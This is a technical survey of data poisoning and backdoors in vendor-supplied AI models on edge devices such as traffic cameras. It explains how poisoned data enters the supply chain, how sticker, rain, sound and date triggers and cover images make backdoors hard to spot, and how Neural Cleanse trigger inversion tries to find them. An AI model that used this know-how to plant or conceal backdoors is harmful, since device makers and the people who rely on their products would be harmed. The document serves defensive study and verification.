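# Poisoned training data in third-party AI models on edge devices: partial poisoning and what a device maker can verify

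## How a vendor's model reaches a device, and where poisoned data can enter

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. An attacker who adds or alters some of those examples can change how the finished model behaves without tampering directly with the model or the product that uses it. A company that builds cameras, vehicles or medical monitors around a model somebody else trained (the device maker) is responsible for how the product behaves, even though the outside party that trained or supplied the model (the vendor) chose the examples.

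Those examples are the training data. For an image classifier, each is a picture paired with a label, such as a photograph of a van with the word "van". The model is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and an image classifier commonly has millions of them. A training program runs the pictures through the calculation, compares the results with the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many thousands of times. The finished product contains the weights but none of the examples, which makes it hard to inspect. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that organizations may not be able to audit weights for vulnerabilities the way they can often audit open-source software.

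An edge device runs the model itself, near the sensor, with limited memory, power and computing capacity. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) gives drones, glucose sensors and heartbeat monitors as examples. Running the model locally allows real-time decisions, keeps private data on the device, saves bandwidth and lets the product work offline. Training often needs more computing power than any edge device has (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024, *SoK*), so it typically happens on large central machines. It also needs pictures and people to label them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, describes gathering and labeling data as an expense that not every organization can afford. Many device makers therefore buy or download a model.

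### From the roadside to the camera

Suppose a company makes traffic cameras and wants each camera to sort passing vehicles by type. It could use a model already on the market, such as NVIDIA's *VehicleTypeNet*, which takes a cropped image of a car and labels it as a coupe, sedan, SUV, van, large vehicle or truck. NVIDIA publishes a model card, a short data sheet, for this classifier and for several related models. The cards give a fair picture of how such a model reaches a device and how many parties are involved. Nothing in them suggests that anyone has poisoned these models.

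The vendor first collects pictures to train the model. NVIDIA trained the vehicle classifier on 60,000 images from a private collection, with a mix of camera heights and angles. For a companion model that finds vehicles in the full frame, NVIDIA's *TrafficCamNet Model Card* lists more than 160,000 images from traffic cameras in one US city and 40,000 from dashboard cameras. Outsiders have few chances to add poisoned data when a vendor gathers its own pictures this way, but many when it fills gaps from the web. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that an outsider can place corrupted files online for data-harvesting programs to collect, or submit them directly to a dataset that accepts contributions. In either case, the outsider never deals with the vendor or the device maker.

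Somebody must then label the pictures. NVIDIA had people do this in-house for the vehicle detector. For another model in the same family, it lists a mixture of automated and human labeling. Other vendors hire contractors, and a dishonest labeler can label chosen photographs of trucks as "van" without access to the vendor's code. With automated labeling, whoever supplied the labeling software can mislabel pictures in the same way. Someone who contributes pictures through the web can poison the data even if the labeling is careful. Vassilev and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker controls the pictures but not the labels. These usually need more poisoned examples than attacks that also control the labels.

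The next stage is training, where the vendor's own staff have the most power. Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker at this stage might control part of the data, the labels, the weights or the training code, which in their account includes third-party software libraries. A dishonest vendor controls all of these, but a single insider needs only write access to the folder of training pictures to add some.

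Vendors also usually start with a base model that someone else has trained on a large general collection of pictures, then continue training it on their own, a step called fine-tuning. NVIDIA, for example, supplies base models trained on a subset of Google's public OpenImages collection for developers to retrain before use. The supplier of a base model therefore influences every product built on it, and so does anyone who managed to get pictures into the supplier's data. Goldblum and colleagues discuss attacks that poison this earlier training so that the effect persists even after fine-tuning on clean data.

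An honest vendor can therefore ship a poisoned model without knowing it. Its staff may have labeled their data correctly and trained the model properly, but started from a base model that had been poisoned by the company that supplied it, or by an outsider through that company. The vendor then releases the model through its official channel under its own name. Oesch and colleagues also point out that an officially released model on an edge device can still contain a backdoor. A device maker that checks the vendor's reputation learns something about the vendor but little about the labeling contractor, the base-model supplier or the contributor from the web.

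The device maker may fine-tune the model again. NVIDIA offers the vehicle classifier in two versions, one for further training on the customer's own pictures and a slimmed-down one for deployment. Further training adapts the classifier to local traffic, but it also adds another batch of data with its own contributors and labelers, and an insider who poisons that data could work for the device maker.

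Quantization, the step before installation, stores the model's weights in fewer bits, typically as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers, so that the model fits and runs on a small device. Nobody normally adds training examples at this step, although rounding makes the model in the camera slightly different from the one the vendor trained. Installation is mostly a matter of copying the model file to the device. An attacker who controls the download could replace the whole file with a backdoored one, a risk that digital signatures address, but could no longer poison the original training run.

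Vehicles and road layouts change, and Wingarz and colleagues note that deployed models need updating as the world no longer matches the training data. Each update that involves new training brings in new pictures, which gives poisoned data another chance to enter. Some of these pictures may come from cameras already in the field, in which case anyone who can drive past a camera can contribute to the training data. The best-documented real poisoning cases took roughly this form. Vassilev and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, where attackers relied on the system to keep learning from incoming data. None of these was a model inside a device, though, and Vassilev and colleagues also caution that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training.

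### Backdoors and the two numbers that describe them

An attacker would gain more from planting a backdoor in the camera's classifier than from making it bad at everything, which the vendor would probably notice. A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a feature of the input or its context that the attacker has chosen.

Suppose trucks pay a higher toll than vans, and an attacker wants certain trucks to pass as vans. The attacker adds a small yellow sticker to the tailgate in some photographs of trucks, labels them "van", and mixes them in with the correctly labeled pictures. Training adjusts the model's weights to reproduce the labels, and the sticker is the easiest feature to use for these pictures. Because no correctly labeled picture contains the sticker, nothing in the rest of the data contradicts the rule "sticker means van".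 The model still classifies trucks without stickers as trucks.

Researchers describe the outcome with two fractions. Write $f(x)$ for the label that the model gives to input $x$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of $n$ ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model handles correctly, where $y_i$ is the correct label of input $x_i$:

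$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

Attack success rate is the share of $m$ inputs meeting the attacker's condition on which the model does what the attacker wants. Here $\tilde{x}_j$ is such an input and $t_j$ is the label the attacker is after:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x}_j)=t_j]$$

A fair count excludes inputs whose correct label is already $t_j$. If $t_j$ is "van", for example, classifying a van with a sticker as a van does not show that the sticker had any effect.

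NVIDIA reports 88% accuracy for the vehicle classifier. A backdoored classifier could have the same accuracy and still label 190 of 200 photographs of trucks with stickers as vans, an attack success rate of 95%. The test images contain no stickers, so the accuracy would be 88% whether the attack success rate was 95% or zero.

### BadNets

The outsourced-training version of this threat goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which Vassilev and colleagues credit as the first backdoor poisoning attack. In the paper's scenario, a user sends a model design and a training set to an outside trainer and gets weights back. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they measure the model's accuracy on a private test set and accept it only if it reaches a threshold. The trainer may do anything to the data, the training settings or the weights, provided the model passes this check.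 A device maker who accepts a vendor's model on its test score is in much the same position as this user.

The first experiments used handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues copied training images, lit a single pixel in the bottom right corner, where the originals are always dark, and gave the copies a wrong label. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong label. Compared with a network trained on clean data, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. In another variant, the network was trained to label every digit with the trigger as the next digit up, and this worked on more than 99% of images.

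Because digit recognition is a toy problem, the next experiment used 8,612 photographs of US road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The aim was to make the model classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign.

| Model | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker classified as speed limits |
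|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues fairly call the average accuracies on clean images comparable, but the results varied more by class. The bomb model's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 points. A buyer who compared each class against the same model trained on clean data would have had reason to question that drop, but buyers do not usually have such a model. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and tested the network on a single photograph of it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

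The experiment most relevant to device makers tested whether a backdoor survives retraining. A user downloads a US road-sign network that an attacker has trained to give any sign with a sticker a random wrong label, then adapts it to Swedish signs using only clean Swedish pictures. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from an original without the backdoor. Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it, since the adapted network scored 61.6% on signs with the sticker, against 70.2% for the network without the backdoor.

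In a stronger form of the attack, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons (units of the network) that became active only when a sticker was present, and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 before handing the network over. Accuracy on signs with stickers then fell to 45.1%, which is the source of the paper's often-quoted 25% drop. The change also lowered accuracy on signs without stickers, to 68.3%.

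The experiment tested only one kind of retraining, in which a hypothetical user replaced the last three layers of the network and left the earlier ones alone. The neurons that responded to the sticker were in those earlier layers, so the result may not apply to a device maker who retrains every layer. The backdoor was also designed to cause random mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a backdoor with a specific target, such as getting a stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign, would survive the same retraining.

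Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular place to download models. Of the entries linked there, 22 had no checksum, a short code that lets a user confirm that a file is intact. One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch. The owner had probably just updated the file and forgotten to update the checksum.

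*BadNets* assumed that the attacker trained the model. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) divides later work into attacks by whoever supplies the model and attacks by someone who can only insert examples into the victim's training set. *BadNets* has elements of both, because its malicious trainer planted the backdoor by adding examples that a labeling contractor could, in principle, also add. According to *FIGhost* (2025), early backdoors that worked on digital images were hard to use outdoors, and researchers have increasingly turned to physical triggers such as traffic cones and laser points. *FIGhost* hides its own trigger in fluorescent ink on traffic signs.

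The malicious-vendor route still works on current models. In *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), researchers acted as a dishonest supplier of NanoJev, one of a family of open models that applications use to make decisions, and poisoned 5% or 10% of its training data with a short text trigger. The model gave the attacker's answer on 2% of inputs with the trigger before the attack and on 76.1% to 100% afterwards, depending on the trigger, the training method and the amount of poison. Overall accuracy rose from 84.0% to at least 90.4%, so a buyer choosing between the two versions by test score would have picked the poisoned one.

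### What the device maker holds

The traffic-camera company usually ends up with a file of weights, a test score and a contract. The score may not cover everything the model detects. NVIDIA's vehicle detector finds cars, people, road signs and two-wheelers, but NVIDIA's published results cover only cars, because detecting cars is the intended use. A customer who wanted to count cyclists would have no published accuracy figure for them, even for ordinary images with no attack involved.

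Vendors seldom supply the training data with the model file. They have ordinary commercial reasons to withhold it, since the pictures cost money to collect and a competitor could use them. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Is it possible to request dataset you used for the training?*, a developer asked for the pictures used to train the vehicle classifier. The reply was that the dataset is proprietary and not public.

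## Partial poisoning: what the attacker controls and which inputs are affected

"Partial poisoning" has no settled definition. Researchers use "partial" to mean that the attacker changed only some of the training data, and also to mean that the model goes wrong on only some inputs. For example, an attacker might change some of a classifier's training pictures so that it mistakes trucks for vans only when they have a yellow sticker. This poisoning is partial in both senses.

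*Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), which studies attacks that make a model worse at everything, uses "partial" to describe how much of the training data an attacker can alter. Earlier designers of such attacks had assumed that they could alter every training example, but this paper considers an attacker who can alter only some. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) uses "partial poisoning" in the same way. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors, uses "partial" to describe which inputs are affected. A "partial backdoor" has a trigger that works only on images of one class.

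The two senses of "partial" are independent. An attacker who alters 0.5% of the training pictures may affect every vehicle with a sticker, while one who alters 5% may affect only trucks with stickers in the rain. Device makers are usually concerned with attacks that are partial in both senses, where somebody poisons part of the data so that the model misbehaves on chosen inputs. The amount of poisoned data determines how hard the attack is to carry out, and whether anyone notices it depends largely on which inputs the attacker chose.

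### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

A threat model describes the attacker. Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. For a model inside a device, it helps to split capability into access to the training data and access to the place where the device is running, because different people may have these two kinds of access.

Attackers differ in how much of the model's behavior they want to change. *Fragile Giants* (2024) distinguishes attacks that lower accuracy overall, attacks that change the answer for particular inputs, and "subpopulation" attacks on a whole group of inputs, such as all trucks. Both *Fragile Giants* and *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, class backdoors as attacks on particular inputs. A model that is bad at everything would probably fail the vendor's own tests, so the narrower attacks matter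 more here.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, distinguish "full control", where the attacker trains the model, from "partial control", where someone else trains it and the attacker can interfere only with the data and perhaps the labels. Labeling contractors and web contributors have only partial control, so unlike a dishonest vendor, they run the risk that whoever trains the model may look at the images. Guo and colleagues point out that wrong labels are easy to spot when somebody checks, so a dishonest contractor depends on the labels going unchecked.

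The attacker may need to know little. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (Xin, Lyu and Ma, 2023) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model's design or training and uploads a few recordings to a crowdsourced collection. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who knows the model's design and training settings, but not its weights or the data from other sources.

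The last part of the threat model is the attacker's access to the device at run time. Few outsiders can tamper with the software in a roadside camera, but the camera photographs whatever drives past, so anyone can give it an input by driving by in a truck with a sticker on it. A heart monitor strapped to a patient is much harder to reach. An attacker who cannot get near the device has to choose a trigger condition that will occur without their help.

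The attacker's goal can be written as a formula. Let $f_0$ be the model that honest training would have produced, $f$ the poisoned model, $A$ the set of inputs that the attacker wants to affect, and $t(x)$ the answer that the attacker wants for input $x$. The ideal attack gives

$$f(x)=\begin{cases} t(x) & \text{if } x \in A\\ f_0(x) & \text{if } x \notin A\end{cases}$$

Outside $A$, the poisoned model matches the honest one, including its mistakes. Real attacks only approximate this. Attack success rate measures how closely the first line holds. Clean accuracy tests the second line on ordinary inputs, but a narrow backdoor can also violate that line on inputs that carry the trigger but lie outside $A$. The share of those inputs that get the attacker's answer is the misfire rate, which most papers call a false positive rate.

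### From any sticker to a sticker in the rain

In the broadest kind of backdoor, called source-agnostic, $A$ contains every input with the trigger, whatever else the input shows. An attacker tends to get this kind without trying. Tang and colleagues put a box-shaped mark on 200 images of one type of German traffic sign, 0.5% of the training data, and labeled them as another type. The resulting model gave the attacker's label to 99.6% of marked images of the original type, but also to 54.6% of marked images across all 43 types. Using 2,000 images of the same type raised the share across all types to 67.1%, and spreading 2,000 images over ten types raised it to 95.8%.

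Tang and colleagues then put the mark on random pictures that belonged to none of the classes. The model gave the attacker's label at least 98.7% of the time, so the mark alone was nearly enough to determine the label. In the toll example, an attacker who put stickers only on trucks in the training pictures should therefore expect the model to label some sedans with similar stickers as vans too. A driver with a yellow bumper sticker who notices the error might lead someone to the backdoor.

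A source-specific backdoor avoids this by activating only when the trigger appears on an input from a class the attacker chose. To build one, the attacker adds "cover" images alongside the poisoned ones, showing other vehicles with the sticker and their correct labels. The training data then fits the rule "truck with sticker means van" but not "sticker means van." A reviewer who noticed the stickers would find some of them on correctly labeled cars.

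Tang and colleagues needed to contaminate only 2.1% of the traffic-sign data to do this, counting the cover images. The backdoor still misfired on about one in eight signs of other types that carried the trigger. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *CASSOCK*, got similar results from the basic method, then reduced the misfires by using a faint, see-through trigger in the poisoned images and a solid one in both the cover images and the attack itself. Because the model had learned to mislabel signs of the chosen type from a faint trigger, a solid one had a strong effect on them. It mostly had no effect on other signs, since the cover images had paired it with correct labels. Their most precise version also built the trigger out of features typical of the target class.

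Attacks do not always achieve this precision. *T-Backdoor* (2026) tested a source-specific attack on spiking neural networks, which process brief pulses instead of whole frames and suit sensors that record changes in brightness. With three source classes, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time, but it also took effect on 27% to 41% of triggered inputs from other classes. The paper concludes that the training method needs more work for source-specific attacks.

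In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) instead describe a backdoor that requires both the trigger and an everyday feature unrelated to the model's task. A face-recognition system might identify anyone in sunglasses as the administrator, but only if they are smiling. They call the backdoor "horizontal" because the feature can appear in any class. For example, anyone can smile, and any road sign can get rained on. The attacker again needs cover images, in this case of people wearing sunglasses but not smiling, labelled with their correct names.

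Three of these groups used the same collection of German traffic signs, which allows a rough comparison. But they used different networks, triggers and amounts of poison, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Signs the attacker wants to affect | Source | Attack success rate | Misfire rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sign with the trigger | Tang and colleagues | 95.8% | – |
| One type of sign with the trigger | Tang and colleagues | 97% | 12.1% |
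| One type, basic method | Wang and colleagues | 93.4% | 15.1% |
| One type, most precise version | Wang and colleagues | 96.2% | 1.9% |
| Any sign with the trigger in rain, attacker supplies data | Ma and colleagues | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Any sign with the trigger in rain, attacker controls training | Ma and colleagues | 99.2% | 0.6% |

Narrowing the condition evidently reduces the attacker's success rate only slightly, but it requires more poisoned data. In the version where the attacker only supplies data, poisoned and cover images made up 12% of the training set, which a single labeler might struggle to arrange. At 4%, success was still as high as 92%, and misfires in dry weather stayed below 5%. At 1%, the attack worked 72.4% of the time and misfired 21.5% of the time, so the backdoor was no longer very specific to rain.

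Ma and colleagues also added the rain with image-editing software and used a plain white square as the trigger, so the traffic-sign results are weak evidence about real weather. The attack was harder to carry out on faces than on signs. When the attacker supplied only data, it succeeded 92.6% of the time with smiling as the extra condition and 98.4% with eyeglasses. But in the eyeglasses version, 7.5% of pictures of people in glasses got the attacker's label without any trigger, and an ordinary test can reveal such errors.

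In an experiment closer to a product, Ma and colleagues trained YOLO-V4, a widely used program for finding objects in pictures, to miss people wearing a particular blue T-shirt in the rain. They added 552 rainy pictures to the training data with the box marking the person in the T-shirt deleted, and 552 dry ones with the box left in. The model then missed the person in 87 of 100 test pictures that met both conditions. It also missed 5 of 100 people wearing the T-shirt in dry weather and 4 of 100 wearing other T-shirts in the rain. Because the attacker controlled the training, the experiment represents a dishonest vendor, not a dishonest labeler.

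The attack was less reliable on medical images. In a skin-diagnosis task, the extra condition was that the patient was under 55, which is hard to tell from a picture of a skin lesion. The attack succeeded 75.9% of the time and misfired 16.3% of the time. Training the model to estimate the patient's age too raised the success rate to 90.8% and lowered the misfire rate to 7.6%. An attacker can only use a condition that the model can detect, but a vendor can secretly train the model to detect more than its job requires.

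Attackers can also combine these conditions. When Ma and colleagues restricted the rain backdoor to a few types of sign, it still worked more than 85% of the time. Each added condition helps conceal the backdoor but gives the attacker fewer opportunities, since a backdoor that requires a truck, a sticker and rain works only when all three are present. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) notes that most defenses target source-agnostic backdoors.

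### A class that fails without any trigger

An attacker can also make the model fail on an entire group of ordinary inputs without using a trigger. $A$ is then much larger than in a rain backdoor, since it might include every truck on the road. But the attacker needs no access at run time, because nobody has to place a sticker. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced this kind of attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* and proved that, under some assumptions, no defense against it is possible.

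In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tried a simple form of partial poisoning on a system much like the traffic camera, but using sound instead of images. Microphones at intersections in Melbourne supplied about 9,600 clips of single vehicles in six classes. Cars accounted for 84.4% of the clips and trucks for 2.7%, or about 260. Dahme turned each clip into a spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's frequencies change over time, and trained a small image-style network on these pictures. For the attack, Dahme changed the label on some truck clips to "car" and left the sound files unchanged.

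The attacker in this scenario needs write access to one unprotected step in data preparation, such as the label file. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Truck clips relabeled | Share of all clips | Overall accuracy | Trucks classified as cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 1% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 2% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

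Changing 48 labels apparently made the model almost useless for trucks with no effect on its overall score. Dahme explains why the score moves so little. Let $p$ be the share of test inputs that the attack affects, and let $a$ and $a'$ be the model's accuracy on those inputs before and after the attack. If nothing else changes, then

$$\text{drop in overall accuracy} = p\,(a-a') \le p$$

Trucks are 2.7% of the clips, so a model that misses every truck loses at most 2.7 percentage points of overall accuracy. The same reasoning holds for any sensor and any type of model, so failures are easiest to hide in rare classes. Some rare classes, such as cyclists at night or an unusual heart rhythm, are among those a product most needs to get right.

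The formula is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence than its headline figure suggests. A program that always answered "car" would score about 84%, so the clean model's 87.6% was not impressive. The 48 poisoned clips made up 0.5% of the whole dataset, but 26% of the truck clips in the training set, which numbered only about 182. Dahme acknowledges that the small number of truck clips partly explains the high success rate.

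Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. By the formula, misclassifying 95.7% of trucks should have lowered overall accuracy by up to 2.6 points, yet accuracy was unchanged with 48 relabeled clips. Either the unpoisoned model already misclassified many trucks, perhaps as buses, or the poisoned model happened to do better on other vehicles. Per-class results for the unpoisoned model would show which, but the paper does not give them. The table's last row also lists 192 relabeled truck clips, more than the training set contained.

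Dahme also tried to turn the attack into a backdoor by adding a small white square to the spectrograms of the 48 relabeled clips. The model classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the square. Dahme suggests that the square had no effect because, with a quarter of the truck examples mislabeled, the model no longer had a consistent representation of truck sounds.

When an attacker tries to plant a narrow backdoor on a rare class, the poison may spill over to the whole class and become much easier to find. Dahme lists class-by-class accuracy as a defense that catches the relabeling attack but misses the backdoor. In this experiment, it would have caught both.

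### Conditions that a camera or microphone could meet

Most of the triggers so far are marks that researchers pasted into image files. An attacker outside a laboratory has to put the trigger in front of a sensor. Guo and colleagues list the changes in conditions under which a visual trigger must then still work, including changes in viewpoint, distance and lighting.

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well a naive trigger works when its position or size changes. They trained models that find and label objects in a picture, always with a small patch in the top left corner as the trigger, and then tried the patch in 144 positions across the image. It worked about 4% of the time on average. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels worked 76% or 87% of the time, depending on how they inserted it, if it appeared in the same corner at the same size. Enlarging or shrinking the patch noticeably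 reduced that rate. On a real road, a sticker on a truck will rarely appear in the same few pixels of the image twice.

Liu and colleagues used an ordinary mug as the trigger. They photographed it from several angles and pasted it into training pictures at many sizes and positions, so that the model learned to respond to the mug wherever it appeared. They made the trigger easy to see because a camera may miss the faint patterns that work well in image files. There is little need to hide the trigger, because a mug doesn't look suspicious.

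An everyday object or event that serves as a trigger is often called a semantic trigger. *BadDet+* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which a particular T-shirt hid its wearer from an object detector, and others that used a basketball. It also cites work showing that triggers pasted in by software transfer poorly to real traffic signs. *CIS-BA* (2025) mentions attacks in which the trigger is the angle of an object or a combination of objects, so the attacker adds nothing foreign to the scene. It notes that objects rarely appear at unusual angles in the real world.

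Sounds can also trigger backdoors. Xin and colleagues mixed rain, a whistle or birdsong into 5% of the training recordings for three small sound classifiers, two of which recognized ten spoken words. The attack success rate was between 96% and 100% for all three sounds. They also recorded speech with real cicadas in the background and report that the attack still worked well. Rain or birdsong can set off such a backdoor without the attacker being present. However, Xin and colleagues note that a common sound activates the backdoor more often, which makes it easier to discover.

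Another trigger was an ultrasonic tone that people cannot hear. It worked on one set of recordings but only 14.6% and 2.5% of the time on the two word-recognition models, because the recordings for those models had a sampling rate too low to capture the tone. A cheap sensor with a low sampling rate can therefore block some triggers by accident.

Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, tested triggers over the air. Their attacker is a dishonest supplier of a base model, not someone who slips recordings into another company's data. The attacker downloads a public speech model, retrains it with a backdoor and publishes the result for others to adapt. Because the attacker doesn't know what task the model will be adapted for, they can't design the backdoor to produce a particular answer, so it only makes the output useless.

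One loudspeaker played speech and another played the trigger, a siren, each a meter from a laptop's microphone. The backdoored model got 82.7% of words wrong with the siren and 16.6% without it. The siren raised the error rate of the model without the backdoor from 15.3% to 24.8%, so noise alone explains only a small part of the backdoored model's extra errors. Retraining the whole model extensively for its new task could remove the backdoor, but Yun and colleagues consider this expensive, and it must be repeated for each task.

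They also made a backdoor that needed a beep followed by a bark. The error rate was 81.9% when the sounds came in that order and 12.5% when they were reversed, close to the 11.4% for clean speech. Dogs and beeping appliances are common, but the sequence is rare enough that a device's owner might never hear it by chance.

Some triggers belong to the setting more than to any object or sound in it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) uses the speaker's identity, so a voice assistant could behave normally for everyone except one person. It also cites an attack triggered by the acoustics of a particular room. A camera's image classifier receives only pixels, so it cannot respond to the date unless the product prints the date on the frame or supplies it as a separate input. Models that take text as input can get the date more easily, and an attack called SilentCall uses a date as its trigger. A backdoor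 can also stay inactive until the device maker quantizes the model.

### What the average score hides

Suppose the traffic-camera company has 10,000 ordinary test images, including 300 of trucks. Someone who knows about the yellow sticker prepares 200 more images of trucks with the sticker and 200 of cars with it. This table uses invented figures to show the share of images that each model labels correctly.

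| Model (invented figures) | All ordinary images | Ordinary trucks | Trucks with sticker | Cars with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 88.0% | 85% | 85% | 89% |
| Backdoor for any vehicle with the sticker | 87.9% | 85% | 4% | 5% |
| Backdoor for trucks with the sticker | 87.9% | 84% | 5% | 86% |
| Trucks relabeled as cars, no trigger | 85.6% | 4% | 4% | 89% |

The company normally sees only the first column of figures. Both backdoored models score within 0.1 points of the clean one, a difference of about ten images, and two training runs on clean data could easily differ by that much. The ordinary test images contain no stickers, so $p$ in Dahme's formula is zero. Even if five of the 10,000 images showed trucks with stickers, getting all five wrong would lower the score by only 0.05 points.

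The model trained on relabeled trucks loses more accuracy. It recognizes 12 of the 300 ordinary trucks, while the clean model recognizes 255, and those 243 extra errors lower the average by 2.4 points. A company might investigate the drop if it had the clean model for comparison, but it would accept the model if it had only been promised "about 85%". Scoring each class separately exposes the fault, since no buyer would expect 4% accuracy on trucks.

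Splitting the results by class does not expose the two backdoors. To find them, the company would need to test images of vehicles with stickers, which it has no reason to prepare unless it already suspects yellow stickers. Even then, an engineer who tried the sticker on a car would find the broader backdoor but miss the one that affects only trucks. If the truck backdoor also required rain, testing the right sticker on a truck on a dry day would miss it too.

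## First view: test the model that was delivered

Security researchers disagree about where a device maker should focus its effort. Some think it should examine the model it has received before installing it.

Anyone who poisoned the data, from a labeling contractor to the supplier of the base model, would have done so before the company received the model, and any records of their work belong to someone else. The argument for testing the delivered model is that poisoned data can only affect the camera through the weights, and the company has all of those. Inspecting them therefore covers every route into the training data at once and requires no trust in the vendor.

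IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, based its TrojAI program on this reasoning. The program started work in 2020 and uses "trojan" to mean a backdoor. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), explains that many organizations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. TrojAI therefore concentrated on finished models and mostly left inspecting training data to others.

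Ordinary test pictures don't contain the trigger, so inspectors have to search for a trigger they have never seen, or for the traces a backdoor leaves in the weights.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion means searching for an input change that would act as a trigger. Bolun Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method for image classifiers, in 2019, and much of the later work builds on it.

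Neural Cleanse relies on a backdoor needing only a small change to a picture to trigger it. To make a classifier without a backdoor label every picture "van", an inspector would have to change a large part of each picture, because coupes and trucks differ from vans in many ways. If the model has learned that a yellow sticker means "van", changing a patch the size of the sticker is enough. An inspector who doesn't know about the sticker can still measure, for each class, how small a change would make the model assign every picture to that class.

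The inspector needs some clean pictures and begins with one class, $t$. A program then adjusts a mask and a pattern. The mask $m$ sets how much of each pixel to cover, from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it), and the pattern $\Delta$ sets the replacement colors. Applied to a picture $x$, they give

$$A(x,m,\Delta)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The program looks for the smallest mask that works, by solving

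$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t,\,F(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

$X$ is the set of clean pictures, and $F$ gives the model's scores for all the classes. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the scores move away from class $t$. The last term adds up the mask over all pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how much the mask's size counts. Neural Cleanse adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the mask shrinks while the pattern still works on nearly all of the pictures. The search uses gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's output. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights while the pictures stay fixed.

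Repeating the search for every class gives a list of mask sizes, $s_t=\lVert m_t\rVert_1$. The inspector then checks whether any of them is abnormally small, using an anomaly index:

$$I_t=\frac{|s_t-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}},\qquad \text{MAD}=\text{median}_k\,|s_k-\text{median}(s)|$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a mask size from the median, and a single extreme value hardly affects it. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

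Suppose the search on the vehicle classifier gives these mask sizes, in pixels: coupe 310, sedan 265, SUV 340, van 38, large vehicle 420 and truck 290. (The figures are invented.) The median is 300 and the MAD is 37.5, so the index for "van" is 262 divided by 55.6, or 4.7. "Large vehicle" also has an index above 2, but its mask is unusually big, which doesn't suggest a shortcut. The inspector would flag the model because of "van" and could then look at the recovered patch, which might resemble a yellow sticker.

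The outlier test needs a reasonable number of classes. A heart monitor might sort rhythms into only two, normal and abnormal. Two mask sizes are always equally far from their median, so both classes get an index of 0.67 whatever the sizes, and the test can never flag either of them.

The search also assumes that one pattern works on every picture. A backdoor that affects only trucks has no such pattern, so the inspector has to search each combination of true class and wrong class separately. Six classes make 30 combinations, and the 43 types of German traffic sign make 1,806.

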